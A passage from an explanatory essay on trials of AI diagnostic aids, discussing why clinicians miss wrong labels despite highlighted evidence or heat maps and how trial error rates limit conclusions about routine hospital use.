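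I think the first explanation better accounts for why clinicians failed to catch wrong labels. A highlight can be faithful and convincing even when the label is wrong, as with the highlighted line about lung adenocarcinoma in the report of a cancer that had spread from the colon. The clinician then needs other information to notice the mistake. Better evidence would reduce the number of wrong labels, but it wouldn't make the remaining ones easier to catch.

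The second explanation is still right about what remains untested, because none of these trials used a classifier restricted to its highlighted evidence and compared clinicians who saw that evidence with clinicians who saw only the label. Such a trial would also need to include wrong labels and report the precision of the highlighted evidence.

### From short trials to routine work

Short trials can show that people follow wrong advice, and whether a particular highlight changes this under controlled conditions. They can't measure how often people would follow wrong advice in a hospital, because the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong. The advice was wrong for 25% of the films in the trial with boxes and 30% in the trial by Kayser and colleagues. In Jabbour's trial, biased models supplied half of the AI ratings.

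Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on that choice. If the average effects in Jabbour's trial held everywhere, ratings without heat maps would do more harm than good once a biased model handled more than about 20% of cases. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33%. The difference between these thresholds is very uncertain because the trial did not establish that heat maps reduce the harm from a biased model.

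Clinicians may also behave differently when errors are rare. If a tool is wrong once in a hundred films, 100 doctors who read eight films each would see about eight wrong suggestions in total, too few to measure how well they catch mistakes. Over several months, doctors might learn which highlights to distrust, or they might stop checking because the tool is usually right. Kayser and colleagues did not follow their participants over time. They also offered double pay to the top 20%, which could have made participants more careful than a tired doctor at the end of a shift.
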